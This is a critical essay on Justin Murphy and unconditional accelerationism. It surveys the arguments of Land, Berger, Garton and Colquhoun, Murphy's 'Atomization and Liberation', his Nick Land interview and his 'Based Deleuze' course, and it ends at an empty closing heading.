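# Justin Murphy and unconditional accelerationism, 2017 to 2020

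## Justin Murphy and the split between left, right and unconditional accelerationism

Justin Murphy is an American political scientist and podcaster who, while teaching at an English university, helped bring accelerationism to an audience beyond the blogs where it developed. Accelerationism is a family of views about what follows from the self-reinforcing growth of capitalism and technology, which accelerationists take to be the central fact of modern history. Left accelerationists (L/Acc) want to use collective planning to redirect technology towards a postcapitalist society. Right accelerationists (R/Acc) want to free capitalism from democratic and egalitarian restraint. Unconditional accelerationism (U/Acc), which a small circle of bloggers and Twitter users worked out from about 2017, holds that neither kind of political programme can direct the process, and that people should try to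 understand it without attaching a programme to it.

In August 2018 Murphy was Lecturer in Governance and Policy at the University of Southampton. He worked on political economy, the media and the determinants of political behaviour and conflict, according to a profile on the philosophy blog Synthetic Zero. He also ran a blog and podcast, *Other Life*, which has released episodes since 2017, most of them an hour to ninety minutes long. His academic work overlapped with these projects; the show notes to an interview he reposted on *Other Life* mention his research into the political ideologies of people who follow the psychologist Jordan Peterson. By September 2019 he had left academic employment and moved back to the United States, and Razib Khan (2019) introduced him in *Browncast Episode 67, Conversation with freelance academic Justin Murphy* as a "post-academic" with a popular YouTube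 channel.

### Deterritorialization and feedback

Accelerationists usually start from a passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to do, or to go further into it and "accelerate the process". They suggested the second, but hedged it with a "might" and a "perhaps" that later readers have tended to drop.

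Deleuze and Guattari called the market's loosening of fixed social arrangements deterritorialization. For example, when villagers leave for wage work in a city and the common land is put up for sale, the obligations that tied them to the village no longer hold.

The British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, interpreted the idea in mechanical terms. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, his 2017 essay for the online magazine Jacobite, begins with negative feedback. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms, so the temperature stays near one value. The governor on a steam engine keeps the speed steady by cutting the steam as the engine runs faster. Land equates this correction of drift with territorialization, the holding of a thing in its place.

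Deterritorialization is the opposite case, positive feedback, in which a change amplifies itself. A disturbance that doubles on every round is about a thousand times larger after ten rounds. Land's historical example is the loop between commerce and industry, in which sales pay for machines, the machines make more goods to sell, and the larger market pays for more machines. Land argues that capitalism is this loop, that it has no purpose beyond its own growth, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

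Land draws a political conclusion from this that matters a good deal for U/Acc. Deliberation takes time, so if events speed up and deliberation does not, institutions have less and less time to decide anything. By the time a public debate about acceleration gets going, it is probably too late to act on the result. But this is an argument by analogy, and Land measures neither the growth nor the shrinking time for decisions. Real economies also contain many stabilizing mechanisms, such as central banks, welfare states and cartels, and Deleuze and Guattari themselves thought that capitalism keeps re-fixing what it has loosened. Land admits such "compensations" but treats them as mere delays. Whether accelerating or stabilizing loops prevail in the long run is an empirical question, and Land more or less assumes the answer.

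The British critic Benjamin Noys named this tendency accelerationism in 2010. He meant the word as a criticism, but the people he was criticizing and their successors adopted it. David Cunningham's *A Marxist heresy?* (2015) reviews two books that trace the tendency back well before 2010: *#Accelerate*, a 2014 anthology edited by Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian, and Noys's own *Malign Velocities*.

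### Three positions on the same process

The left wing of the movement dates from 2013, when Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, theorists who had both emerged from philosophy blogs, published their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. In a passage reproduced on the arts wiki Monoskop, they divided the left between an accelerationist politics at ease with complexity and technology and a "folk politics of localism, direct action, and relentless horizontalism". *speed trials*, Fillip's interview with the pair, opens by listing the manifesto's other claims: that global problems need universal solutions, that the left had failed to challenge neoliberalism, and that it should salvage the usable parts of the present system for a postcapitalist one instead of rejecting capitalism whole.

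Put the same three questions to each camp and the disagreement turns out narrower than the labels suggest.

| | Left (L/Acc) | Right (R/Acc) | Unconditional (U/Acc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is accelerating? | Technology, which capitalism develops and also holds back | Capital, which for Land is the same thing as technological acceleration | Capital and technology together, as one process |
| Can anyone direct it? | Yes, through collective planning | No, though politics can slow it for a time | No, whether from the left or the right |
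| What should people do? | Build a postcapitalist society out of the tools capitalism has made | Free capitalism from democratic and egalitarian restraint | Act as they think good, without expecting to steer the whole |

Left and right accelerationism disagree about whether technology can be separated from capitalism. Srnicek and Williams need it to be separable, since otherwise there would be nothing to carry over into the next society. Land calls the distinction "wholly artificial". He argues that anything that can keep feeding social acceleration is capital by nature, so a left accelerationism can never gain serious momentum. But this makes his claim true by definition. If a planned economy drove technology forward, Land would have to call it capital, so no possible event could count against his claim.

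A more practical objection to L/Acc came from the left. In *The Future is the Past*, Rosa Janis (2018) credited left accelerationists with seeing that capitalism was decaying and no longer speeding up, so that automation and shorter hours had become things to demand, but she did not see how they could win these demands. She argued that capitalists would not hand over production peacefully, that taking it from them would require at least a revolution, and that the manifesto's followers had ended up clinging to the left of the British Labour Party.

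Right and unconditional accelerationism hardly differ in the first two rows; the main difference is in the third. Land tied his account of capital to neoreaction, the anti-democratic online movement that he and the American programmer Curtis Yarvin shaped. U/Acc keeps his account of capital without the allegiance to neoreaction. Matt Colquhoun, who writes the blog Xenogothic and was one of U/Acc's main defenders, looked back on the reasoning in a September 2020 post, *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*. Colquhoun wrote that the left and right factions had only "put different coloured carts before the same horse", and had fed a criticism of political institutions back into those institutions. The rejection of praxis, meaning organised political action to change society according to a theory, is called anti-praxis, and its defenders distinguish it from doing nothing.

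None of the positions in the table calls for making capitalism worse until it collapses, though many people believe all accelerationists want this. Land wants capitalism to flourish, and Srnicek and Williams want to reuse its machinery, which would be harder after a collapse. In 2014 the critic Malcolm Harris described accelerationism as an attempt to "speed the system toward its inevitable doom", and the philosopher Pete Wolfendale answered that nobody had ever held such a position. Colquhoun recounts the exchange in Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast*, a January 2023 retrospective, and also discusses a 2013 essay by the cultural theorist Mark Fisher. Fisher argued that capitalism produces some desires and processes it cannot contain, and that these are the ones to accelerate, rather than whatever is worst. The retrospective also quotes *Anti-Oedipus*, which suggests that collapse is unlikely in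 any case because social machines feed on the crises they cause.

Wolfendale went too far, however, in saying that "nobody" held the view he disowned. Land quotes an 1848 speech by Karl Marx as a founding text. In it, Marx supported free trade because it pushes class conflict to the extreme and so "hastens the social revolution", which is close to that view. Still, the popular belief that all accelerationists hold it is wrong.

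### The scene of 2017 and 2018

The record of who wrote what is incomplete because much of the writing appeared on personal blogs, some of which no longer exist. In October 2008, five years before the manifesto, Williams described capital on his blog as an "alien life-form" that uses people as moving parts. *Notes on Blacceleration*, published in the art journal e-flux, quotes the post. Williams later deleted the blog, but Xenogothic treats those posts as the proper starting point for U/Acc, ahead of anything by Land.

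Land's 2017 essay gave a different account, in which left accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialism and a "new generation" of unconditional accelerationists had taken over. Readers could find them under the Twitter hashtag #Rhetttwitter. This account makes U/Acc a continuation of Land's own theory by younger writers. Colquhoun's traces it to a co-author of the left manifesto, which gives readers less reason to suspect that U/Acc is R/Acc under a more polite name.

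Most of the defining texts appeared in 2017. On 11 May the Guardian published a long article by Andy Beckett that introduced accelerationism to a general readership, though Colquhoun later complained that it conflated the rival positions. Vincent Garton and Edmund Berger wrote the essays that set out the unconditional case against steering capital. Colquhoun dates the "U/Acc blogosphere" to 2016 to 2018 and, in Xenogothic's *Cyberfeminist Beginnings, Cyberfeminist Ends*, remembers 2018 as its exciting year. The circle on Twitter was now called Cave Twitter, and the writers Amy Ireland and Nyx Land were developing gender accelerationism (G/Acc) alongside U/Acc.

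Vast Abrupt, an online journal of theory and fiction, published longer pieces. In 2018 these included Nyx Land's *Gender Acceleration: A Blackpaper*, which links the position of trans women to the history of computing, and the transcript of Murphy's interview with Nick Land. Xenogothic provided ongoing commentary on the scene. Synthetic Zero was somewhat peripheral to it and focused more on ecology and local self-government than on capital as an alien intelligence.

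On 18 August 2018, Murphy joined one of Synthetic Zero's writers for a livestream about accelerationism, alternative communities and patchwork, Yarvin's proposed world of many small independent political units among which people can move. Afterwards, the writer jokingly proposed the word "altceleration" for slowing some technological systems down while speeding others up. An unconditional accelerationist would have to say that nobody can do this. Evidently, people could take part in this circle, as guests or hosts, without sharing its central claim.

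Other records of Murphy's involvement are harder to date. *Patchwork, A Reader*, an anthology by Cave Complex, places his essay "Atomization and Liberation" directly after Land's "The Atomization Trap", among texts by Yarvin, Garton and the investor Peter Thiel, and ends with notes credited to #CaveTwitter. In the interview reposted on Other Life, he defines accelerationism and goes through its right, left and unconditional branches, and the accompanying notes list Land and Berger as main players. So he was contributing essays as well as broadcasting. But unconditional accelerationism had its name and main texts in 2017, and both came from other people.

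Not everyone classifies Murphy as U/Acc. In *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022), Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim place him on the right with Land and Yarvin.

### What became of it

Xenogothic writes that the scene has "dried up completely". The turning point came on 15 March 2019, when a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. His 87-page manifesto used the word "accelerationism" once, but journalists focused on the word, and within the year a widely read Vox article presented accelerationism as an idea that inspired racist killers. Violent far-right accelerationists want to provoke a race war and bring down the state. They do hold the make-it-worse doctrine, but they share little beyond the word with U/Acc, which denies that any such act could direct the process. By March 2020, Xenogothic (2020) reported that a new public row over the confusion was breaking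 out every six months, "like clockwork".

Noys (2025) looks for the causes inside the movement. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, a preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities* that e-flux published on 14 November 2025, he argues that accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of technology but merely replaced it with an equally uncritical enthusiasm. They had also depended on blogs and Twitter, which decayed. Noys thinks the misunderstandings grew out of ambiguities in accelerationism itself, and he has a point, given what Land quotes from Marx. Colquhoun partly agrees, saying the movement succumbed to its own conceptual complexity.

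Noys's obituary applies best to left accelerationism. He defines accelerationism as an embrace of technology that aims at a postcapitalist future, which excludes Land, and he never mentions U/Acc. He also grants that the right-wing strain has persisted, and cites as one example effective accelerationism (e/acc), which technology entrepreneurs and engineers launched in 2022. Its followers want deregulated development of artificial intelligence so that consciousness can spread through the universe. E/acc therefore has a programme with a goal, whereas U/Acc holds that no programme can direct the process.

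Murphy was still discussing Land's work in May 2025. The episode list of his *Other Life* for that month includes twenty minutes on a single sentence of Land's 1994 essay "Meltdown".

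## The 2017 essays by Garton and Berger against steering capital

In three short essays published between March and June 2017, Edmund Berger and Vincent Garton argued that nobody can steer capital. The first was Berger's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis*, a blog post from 29 March that Synthetic Zero also carried. Garton (2017) then discussed the state in *Leviathan Rots*, an essay for the publisher Urbanomic. He was a doctoral student in history and political theory at Cambridge at the time. His "Unconditional accelerationism as antipraxis" followed on 12 June, and Colquhoun later quoted long passages from it in *A U/Acc Primer* (2019), an annotated reading list.

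Neither writer sets the argument out in steps. Pieced together from the three texts, with Berger supplying the first four premises and Garton the next two, it runs roughly like this:

1. Capital grows by positive feedback.
2. This growth spreads beyond business and makes society more complex, with more people and things affecting one another.
3. Anyone who wants to steer a society must be able to observe its parts and bring them into a stable arrangement, and rising complexity eventually defeats both.
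4. A government could regain control only by reducing complexity, which would mean obstructing trade, migration and new technology, and this is unlikely to happen.
5. The state cannot do the job in any case, whether people restore a strong central state or break it up into thousands of small ones.
6. People act from inside the process, and what they do mainly serves ends other than their own.
7. So no collective programme, left or right, can direct the process as a whole.

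### Complexity and control

Berger starts from much the same loop as Land. He takes it from Marx's formula for capital, M–C–M′, in which money buys a commodity, the commodity sells for more money, and the larger sum starts the next round. He argues that as the loop spreads, the movement of people, money and goods breaks up customs and governments that had seemed solid.

Berger cites Yaneer Bar-Yam, the founder of the New England Complex Systems Institute, to show that such growth defeats control. Bar-Yam describes most of human civilization as a "control hierarchy", in which people coordinate by passing messages through a chain of command. As societies become more complex, he argues, networks replace these chains, and each manager can supervise fewer people.

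The numbers in the essay come from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby, by way of the historian Andrew Pickering. Ashby built homeostats, machines that keep changing their own settings until they reach a balance with their neighbours. Four homeostats, all connected to each other and with 25 possible states each, have 25⁴, or 390,625, joint states and could settle in a couple of seconds. A hundred would have 25¹⁰⁰ joint states, a number with 140 digits, so the search for a balance would take far longer than the age of the universe. Berger thinks planners face the same search.

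But the result holds only if every machine affects every other. If the hundred are divided into 25 separate groups of four, each group settles in seconds. Pickering himself says that the way to stability is to cut the number of participants and connections. This is a problem for Berger because he wants to refute left accelerationists who favour decentralized planning, which is an attempt to divide the problem in this way. He says it fails for the same reason as central planning but doesn't show this.

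Steering capital also requires less knowledge and control than Berger assumes. He writes that planners must be able to tabulate and command every potential variable, but a government can reduce driving by taxing petrol without knowing where anyone is going.

Berger also cites James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* on the disasters that follow when distant officials manage places they don't understand. He borrows Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather knowledge that millions of people hold in scattered pieces, and the anarchist writer Kevin Carson's claim that this applies to large corporations as much as to governments. He therefore expects big companies to lose control too, and smaller firms and finally individuals to take over. So far, the largest companies have instead grown far bigger than they were in 2017.

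### Restoring the state or multiplying it

Thomas Hobbes, writing around the time of the English Civil War, argued in *Leviathan* that people escape war by submitting to a single sovereign. Garton thinks the idea fails on its own terms. Hobbes especially feared "Enthusiasts", people who claimed that God spoke through them, because someone who answers directly to God need not obey a king. To defeat them, the state has to rule on religious truth. The more they challenge it, the more it behaves like another sect, while a sect that wins power becomes a state.

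Garton rejects both a return to the strong state and a turn to radical democracy. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who supported the Nazi regime, wanted to restore the strong state, and Garton finds the same wish in Land's essay "The Dark Enlightenment". Both men hoped for a powerful sovereign that would leave most of society alone. Garton replies that any state whose survival is in doubt will abandon such limits and try to control whatever might threaten it, including what people think. He says that turning from Hobbes to Rousseau and radical democracy doesn't help either, because the Montagnards of the French Revolution and the Leninists took power to re-educate a corrupted people, and their supposedly temporary dictatorships never ended.

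The other way out is Yarvin's patchwork, a world of tens or even hundreds of thousands of sovereign mini-countries. Garton refuses to call this fascist, since fascist states seek unlimited conquest and patchwork would break up large powers. He objects that competition between states strengthens them. The warring Chinese kingdoms gave way to the Qin Empire, the Greek cities gave way to Alexander's, and the Italian city-states gave Europe the doctrine of reason of state. Garton's objection breaks openly with neoreaction, because Land had taken up patchwork as a way to restrain state power.

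Garton turns instead to Nietzsche, who held that states began in conquest rather than agreement. He also cites two historians: Sanjay Subrahmanyam, who found that migrating elites helped form many states in early modern Asia, and Peter Turchin, who explains large empires by arms races between nomads and settled farmers. Garton reasons that if war made the state, the state is a passing product of larger forces, and that mass production and technology are now making it obsolete. He calls for an "Anti-Leviathan", an outlook that welcomes the break-up of the state and doesn't try to win power.

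The histories show small states repeatedly merging into larger and stronger ones over more than two thousand years. This is a good reason to doubt patchwork, but it gives little reason to expect the state to disappear. Garton mostly asserts that the state is decaying now.

### Which brakes exist

Garton and Berger both argue that institutions have failed to steer capital, and conclude from this that nothing can. A made-up example shows what is missing from that inference.

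Suppose that a stock of 100 grows by 10% each period. If a brake removes a fixed 5 units a period, the stock still reaches 105 and then 110.5, and those 5 units become a smaller share of it each time. But a brake that removes 12% of the grown stock takes 110 down to 96.8, and after another period the stock is about 93.7. At 10% growth, the stock shrinks from one period to the next if the brake removes more than about 9.1% of the grown stock. Whether anyone can slow or stop a feedback loop is therefore an empirical question about which brakes exist and how they scale, and the loop's existence alone doesn't settle it.

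Berger could answer that brakes weaken as complexity rises. If the 12% brake weakened by one percentage point each period, it would fall to 9% by the fourth, and the stock would start growing again. This seems to be the best version of the argument, but it needs evidence on whether actual brakes, such as taxes, capital controls and competition law, have weakened over time. The essays contain almost none. Ashby, Scott and Hayek give reasons to think that managing a complicated system in detail is hard, and Garton's histories are about how states form and fight.

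Berger describes a brake that might work. He accepts that governments could lower complexity by restricting the movement of people, goods and money and by obstructing new technology, and he notes that populists on both sides were already rushing to restrict movement. He says only that the scenario does not seem "very likely". This is a political forecast, and perhaps a good one, but it is a weaker claim than saying that nobody is able to steer capital.

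### What anti-praxis rules out

Critics on the left usually complained that U/Acc "lacks praxis". Berger replied that this was exactly correct in the sense the left usually gives the phrase. Unconditional accelerationists reject any attempt by what he calls a mass subject, such as a party or a nation, to control and navigate the forces of capital. They don't object to praxis in the broad sense of acting in the world, as long as people accept that whatever they build will eventually dissolve. He suggested "anti-collective means of intervention" as a better name than anti-praxis. His examples of permitted action are exit, agorism (trading outside the state's reach to undermine it) and "cypherpolitics", a politics built around cryptography.

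Garton's June essay challenges the question behind the complaint, Lenin's "What is to be done?" He describes two common answers. One is to make things worse so that they get better, which he finds uninteresting and much older than accelerationism. The other, which he attributes to Srnicek and Williams, is to win political hegemony, after which things will simply get better. He calls them "managerialists" in a passage that the website Neon Vagabond reproduces. Both answers assume that humans are in control. Garton's own answer is "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go". An unconditional accelerationist may pursue whatever she thinks "good and right and interesting", as long as she realises that the main ends she serves are not her own and expects no promised land. Garton appeals to the scale of capital and the cosmos, but offers no new evidence that steering must fail.

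Garton denies that this amounts to "Do nothing", which he says would still be an answer to Lenin's question, and the most tedious one available. He seems right. If nobody can steer the process, staying at home steers it no better than marching, so anti-praxis gives no reason to prefer one to the other. In *A U/Acc Primer*, Colquhoun less convincingly compares asking for a praxis of accelerationism to asking for a praxis of the theory of gravity, which he says might mean jumping up and down. But engineers use the theory of gravity all the time, and Colquhoun concedes that capitalism is not as fixed as gravity.

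It is unclear how much collective action anti-praxis permits. Garton would not object to tenants organising a rent strike, provided they think it good and don't mistake it for a step towards directing capitalism. Berger's "anti-collective" wording might exclude the strike, although the tenants would hardly be trying to navigate the whole economy. Synthetic Zero's commentary in *'Leviathan Rots' (Excerpts)* leaned further towards withdrawal. It connected Garton with the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner, who thought the state depended on people's submission, and listed secret societies, cults and monasteries among the quieter ways of leaving. It admitted that none of these would give revolutionaries what they want.

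A long reader comment below Synthetic Zero's copy of Berger's essay contains a better objection than the complaint about praxis. The commenter thought Berger had passed off a claim about the nature of things as a practical one. Berger says that collective control is impossible "in the long-run". Everything falls apart eventually, but people have to cope in the meantime, and they may be asking only for temporary stability. A welfare state that lasts sixty years covers most of a lifetime, and Berger's essay doesn't explain why that shouldn't count as steering. The commenter also warned that if nobody deliberately directs the process, some hidden group will try to.

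### Colquhoun's practice outside institutions

Colquhoun had already tried to clear up the confusion in Xenogothic's *Fragment on the Event of "Unconditional Acceleration"* (2018), where he wrote that readers had assigned far too much human agency to the "we" who are supposed to accelerate the process. His September 2020 post on Xenogothic defined praxis as "institutionalised practice", such as action that a party prescribes, and anti-praxis as "de-institutionalised practice".

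He took the terms from Deleuze's essay "Instincts and Institutions", in which an institution is an organised means of satisfying a tendency, as marriage satisfies sexuality and property satisfies avarice. Colquhoun thinks that political institutions also veto some desires from the start. He says any party in power would have bailed out the bankers after the 2008 crash. He wants people to follow their instincts and let the institutions adapt, as marriage has changed along with sexual relations over the past century.

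Colquhoun argues that not even capitalists control capital, and quotes Fisher's comparison of the economy to the weather. Fisher said that the 2008 crisis was entirely a human affair, yet nobody could will it away. Experts can forecast the economy and profit from it, but they can't change it at a fundamental level. The comparison fits the bailouts poorly, because they altered the course of the crisis and forecasters can't alter the course of a storm.

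Two days later the blogger Adam Fitchett, who writes as Cybertrop(h)ic, objected that Colquhoun still thought of anti-praxis too much as politics, when it could just as well be art, business, science or sport. Colquhoun answered in Xenogothic's *Passing Paradoxes* (2020) that his point had been to move out of pure politics. He placed himself closer to Berger than to Garton and said that, as a "nihilist with principles", he wanted to recast left-wing commitments without disowning them. He also complained that people on Twitter, by calling themselves unconditional accelerationists, made U/Acc a condition of how they acted.

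Colquhoun's version is easier to live by than Garton's, but it is a weaker claim. If the problem is that present institutions limit what people can want, other institutions might do better. Colquhoun does not reject party politics outright and recommends Jodi Dean's writing on a new kind of party. His argument applies to the parties of 2008 and 2020 and leaves open whether a future party could redirect capital.

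### Wielgosz's anti-politics

In December 2025 a Polish journal of political philosophy published an academic defence of U/Acc, *Anty-polityka i Zewnętrze* (*Anti-Politics and the Outside*), by Oskar Wielgosz, a third-year philosophy undergraduate in Toruń. Wielgosz draws mainly on Colquhoun, Berger, Fisher and Garton. He takes Marx's formula from Berger but makes little use of the argument about complexity, and bases his own case on desire. He argues that capitalism has no centre to attack and that it shapes what its opponents want, so protests, demonstrations and party politics give it new identities to sell and help to stabilise it.

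Following Fitchett, Wielgosz holds that anti-praxis need not be political. He recommends experiments in fields such as art and science that change how people feel and what they want, bringing them closer to the "Outside", meaning something radically different from anything they know. He keeps a place for activism but no longer makes it central. He also ties technology to capitalism less tightly than Land does, which leaves people more room to use technology in other ways.

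The largest change is in Wielgosz's conclusion that people who make themselves part of the system can, with the right strategy, reprogramme some of its main mechanisms in the direction of left-wing politics. He distinguishes this from taking the mechanisms over, which he attributes to left accelerationists, and admits that his approach looks like a return to the traditional left. But influencing where these mechanisms develop is at least partly steering them, so Wielgosz has given up much of what Berger and Garton set out to defend. He also holds that capital itself generates the desire for a world beyond capitalism, but doesn't explain why the desire for the Outside should be any different.

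## Murphy's account of accelerationism and his exchange with Nick Land

Murphy made his own case against collective programmes in "Atomization and Liberation", a reply to Land's "The Atomization Trap", which Jacobite published on 6 June 2017. Garton had started from the state and Berger from the economy, but Murphy started from loneliness. He cites research showing that Americans marry less, join fewer clubs and have fewer people to confide in than they used to. Murphy thought people should separate further, rather than come together again as the left has usually proposed. The Cave Complex anthology reprints both essays.

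### Land's trap

Atomization is the breaking up of communities into separate individuals. Land traces it to Protestantism, which made belief a matter for each person's conscience. He thinks its lasting effect was a habit of splitting, in which people who disagreed with a church left it and founded another. He says that atomization, Protestantism, capitalism and modernity are four names for one thing.

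Hardly anyone likes atomization, and Catholics, socialists and nationalists have each tried to rally people against it. Land says they keep losing because people also want to decide for themselves, especially about things that matter to them. Joining a community is one of these decisions. Someone who leaves the city for a religious commune has compared the available ways of life and chosen one, much as a shopper would, so on Land's account every attempt to escape atomization adds to it. He also claims that such communes "reliably fail", but he considers this less important than the private choice to join.

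Land counts both surrender and resistance as advancing atomization, so nothing anyone does could prove him wrong. He also overstates the importance of how a community begins. Most marriages in rich countries also begin with a private choice, yet many still bind two people for life, and children born on a commune didn't choose it at all.

### Murphy's answer

Murphy accepts nearly all of this but objects that atomization stops too soon. He thinks each person is made up of many drives, which capitalism rewards for speaking and acting as one because its legal order needs individuals. Further atomization would break up this single self, and the pieces could combine with pieces of other people in ways nobody has tried. He calls the result "Cyberpositive, AI-aligned Communism", or CAIC. Marx had said that capitalism's productive powers would outgrow its social relations, and socialists took this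 to mean that isolated workers would gather into a class and then a party. Murphy thinks the large factories of Marx's day made that reading attractive, but that the same powers could just as well break up the individual.

Land had already written that individuals can be broken down further, citing the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of smaller agents. Land and Murphy disagree about what people can hope for. Land expects the process to liquidate everything people have ever cared about. Murphy suspects that the process is what revolutionaries meant by liberation, though he grants that it may end in "cold, dead silence" and calls this an open empirical question.

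He also concedes that CAIC has the same structure as the neoreactionary idea of exit and differs mainly in its style and audience, since it is aimed at people from the Marxist tradition. This is a large concession, because a commune and a sovereign corporation may both begin when people leave somewhere but differ in who owns the new place, which Murphy doesn't discuss.

Much of the essay attacks left accelerationism. In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams recommended utopian visions to create hope and get people to act. Murphy compares this to Plato's Noble Lie, a false story that would save a city if the citizens believed it, and writes that "an open-source con game is still a con game". He says the plan works only if people trust it, so its supporters can blame doubters if it fails.

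But many honest arrangements depend on trust. A strike succeeds only if enough workers expect the others to walk out, and an organiser who tells them they can win together isn't lying. Murphy would have to show that such hopes are false, but his figures on friendship and marriage suggest only that organising has become harder.

Murphy thinks nobody can direct capitalism, and his reason resembles Berger's argument from complexity. He calls capitalism a "megamachine", too "richly encrypted" for any person or group to decode, and proposes that people stop trying to restructure anything more complex than they can process. For example, he says that if ten people each split into five parts, and the fifty parts recombine into a new group of ten, they face more than two million possibilities.

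This figure is far too low if each new person is again made of five parts. There are 2,118,760 ways to pick one set of five from fifty, but about 10³⁷ ways to sort all fifty into ten sets of five. The larger number strengthens Murphy's argument that nobody can predict the outcome, but it also makes people less likely to stumble on a good combination. That is as much a problem for his own proposal as for a planner's. He tries to get around it by having people judge each idea by whether it brings them joy, which they can do without understanding the whole.

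### Joy as a test

Murphy takes the test from Spinoza, Nietzsche and Deleuze, and reduces it to the maxim that people should do whatever makes them most joyous. He thinks most people live among sad "if onlys", such as the thought that they would be happy if only they didn't have to work, and that someone who accepts that nobody can redirect capitalism can drop them all at once. Garton had told people that they were free to pursue what they thought good. Murphy's main addition to the 2017 essays is the claim that believing nobody can redirect capitalism itself changes a person.

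To support the claim, he imagines poor manual labourers with the usual activist beliefs who begin to ignore every thought that makes them sad. He expects them to have more energy before and after work, connect more creatively with one another, and show more signs of collective liberation than labourers who keep the activist beliefs.

Murphy cites a 1978 study by the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues, which compared lottery winners with accident victims. He takes it to show that better material conditions don't make people lastingly happier. But a lottery prize gives one person money without changing who has power in the workplace, which is what the activists he is arguing with want to change. He also cites research on system justification, from which he concludes that believing in systemic injustice is more oppressive than believing the system is fair. In a footnote, he says this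 research is meant to explain why people support systems that it might be in their interest to transform. If so, contented workers may be putting up with a bad deal, so their contentment is poor evidence of liberation.

Murphy compares activists who say his method does nothing for them to patients in a drug trial who say they took the pill but didn't. Researchers in a trial can count the leftover pills, but Murphy has no such check, so he can explain away any failure. His most direct evidence, which he follows with "QED", is that the method worked on him.

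He also denies that the maxim permits cruelty, arguing that cruelty provokes reactions that reduce the cruel person's power. This is sometimes true, but many tyrants have stayed in power until they died.

### The interview with Land

*Other Life* released Murphy's conversation with Land, *Ideology, Intelligence, and Capital with Nick Land*, as its 21st podcast episode on 19 July 2018. The episode runs for two hours and 57 minutes. They recorded it online over two sessions, and a bad connection left clicks in the sound. Murphy's show notes list "emancipation and dehumanization" among the topics, along with artificial intelligence, capitalism, Yarvin, religion and Bitcoin, which Land was then writing a book about. The notes don't include either man's conclusions or a separate entry on whether humans can direct capital. Their essays give a better idea of where they disagreed on these subjects.

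Land had treated capitalism as a form of artificial intelligence since the 1990s. In "Machinic Desire" (1993) he described its history as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. In plainer terms, markets test products and firms, discard the failures and spend the gains on better machines, without anyone directing the process. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article from Vilnius University, traces the idea to Kant and to Land's early "libidinal materialism", a theory of impersonal desire. It finds Land persuasive on real tendencies of capitalism, but concludes that contradictions in his account give good reason to doubt that capital has become independent of human subjects.

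Murphy's essay uses the same picture of capital. Whenever people act on an expected reward or punishment, he writes, capital is at work in them, or "more literally, visitation by an alien come to you from the future". He thinks people have survived by obeying these instructions and passing them on. An Other Life lecture from October 2025 likewise describes capital, in Land's view, as an autonomous intelligence from the future.

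Murphy differs from Land on emancipation. Land holds that if anything is being freed, it is capital, and that humans are its temporary hosts. Murphy agrees that humans can't redirect capital, but he thinks they can change how they experience its control by taking themselves apart and recombining. He therefore still sees some human liberation as possible, though much less than the left had in mind.

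Even if capital is intelligent in Land's sense, people may still be able to direct it. A chess program can beat every human player, but its owner can still switch it off or set it to play badly. Calling capital an intelligence therefore doesn't settle which ways of slowing it still work.

### Religion as a defence

A day after the Land episode, JG Michael's podcast Parallax Views (2018) released the interview in which Murphy defined accelerationism and went through its three branches. Michael's summary doesn't give Murphy's wording of the definition. In "Atomization and Liberation", Murphy had called full accelerationism "a belief about the empirical world", a claim about how things are that leaves open what anyone should do.

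The conversation moved on to Land's dark vision of the technological future and then to religion as a "social technology" against the horrors that modernity can unleash. Murphy also talked about his renewed interest in Catholicism and how his faith connected with his radical politics. When he reposted the interview on Other Life, he thanked Michael for drawing "atypically coherent thoughts" out of him and wrote that the questions had helped him make connections he had never made in public.

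Murphy's return to the Church, on the grounds that it protects people from modernity, is hard to reconcile with "The Atomization Trap". Land lists Catholicism first among the movements that fought atomization and lost, and Murphy's return is just the sort of private choice that Land describes. It also fits awkwardly with Murphy's own essay, in which he tells readers to accept atomization. He could reply that a church may shelter its members without steering capitalism, which anti-praxis would allow.

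Murphy named the Frankfurt School philosopher Theodor Adorno as an influence and, to Michael's surprise, compared him with Jordan Peterson. Adorno criticised instrumental reason, the practice of seeking efficient means without asking whether the ends are good. He might well have objected to valuing religion as a social technology, because that treats religion as a means.

### "Based Deleuze"

In late 2019 Murphy published a book, *Based Deleuze*, and built a six-lecture course around it. ("Based" is internet slang for someone who speaks without caring about approval.) The Other Life episode list lists the audiobook's preface under 4 December 2019 and the fourth lecture, "Radical Politics for Control Societies", under 24 April 2020.

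The lecture takes its title from Deleuze's short essay "Postscript on the Societies of Control", which argues that closed institutions such as factories and prisons were giving way to continuous control through codes and networks. Deleuze wrote that individuals had become "dividuals", a word Murphy had used in "Atomization and Liberation" for a self that can be divided. The rest of the reading list is mostly about speech and has nothing by Land, Garton or Berger. It includes Michel Foucault's last lectures on parrhesia (frank speech that puts the speaker at risk), a book on Diogenes the Cynic, and Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on the mathematics of communication.

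Murphy also assigned one of his own talks, from October 2019, in which he said that inappropriate honesty was increasingly "a dominant strategy". In game theory, this means a strategy that gives the best result whatever other people do. The claim is doubtful as a general rule, since many people would lose their jobs by following it. It was more realistic for Murphy, whose patrons now helped fund his work. His advice had become more practical since the essay, and one person could follow it without waiting for a movement.

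Murphy celebrated the paperback in Los Angeles in February 2020 with a live show at which Yarvin talked for almost three hours on topics including benevolent dictatorship, sovereign corporations and his preference for Bernie Sanders. The show is evidence that Murphy was happy to give neoreaction a platform, but weaker evidence that he agreed with it, because in the previous few months he had also released conversations about whether the left could be saved and about the "anti-woke left".

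### What he called himself and whom he drew on

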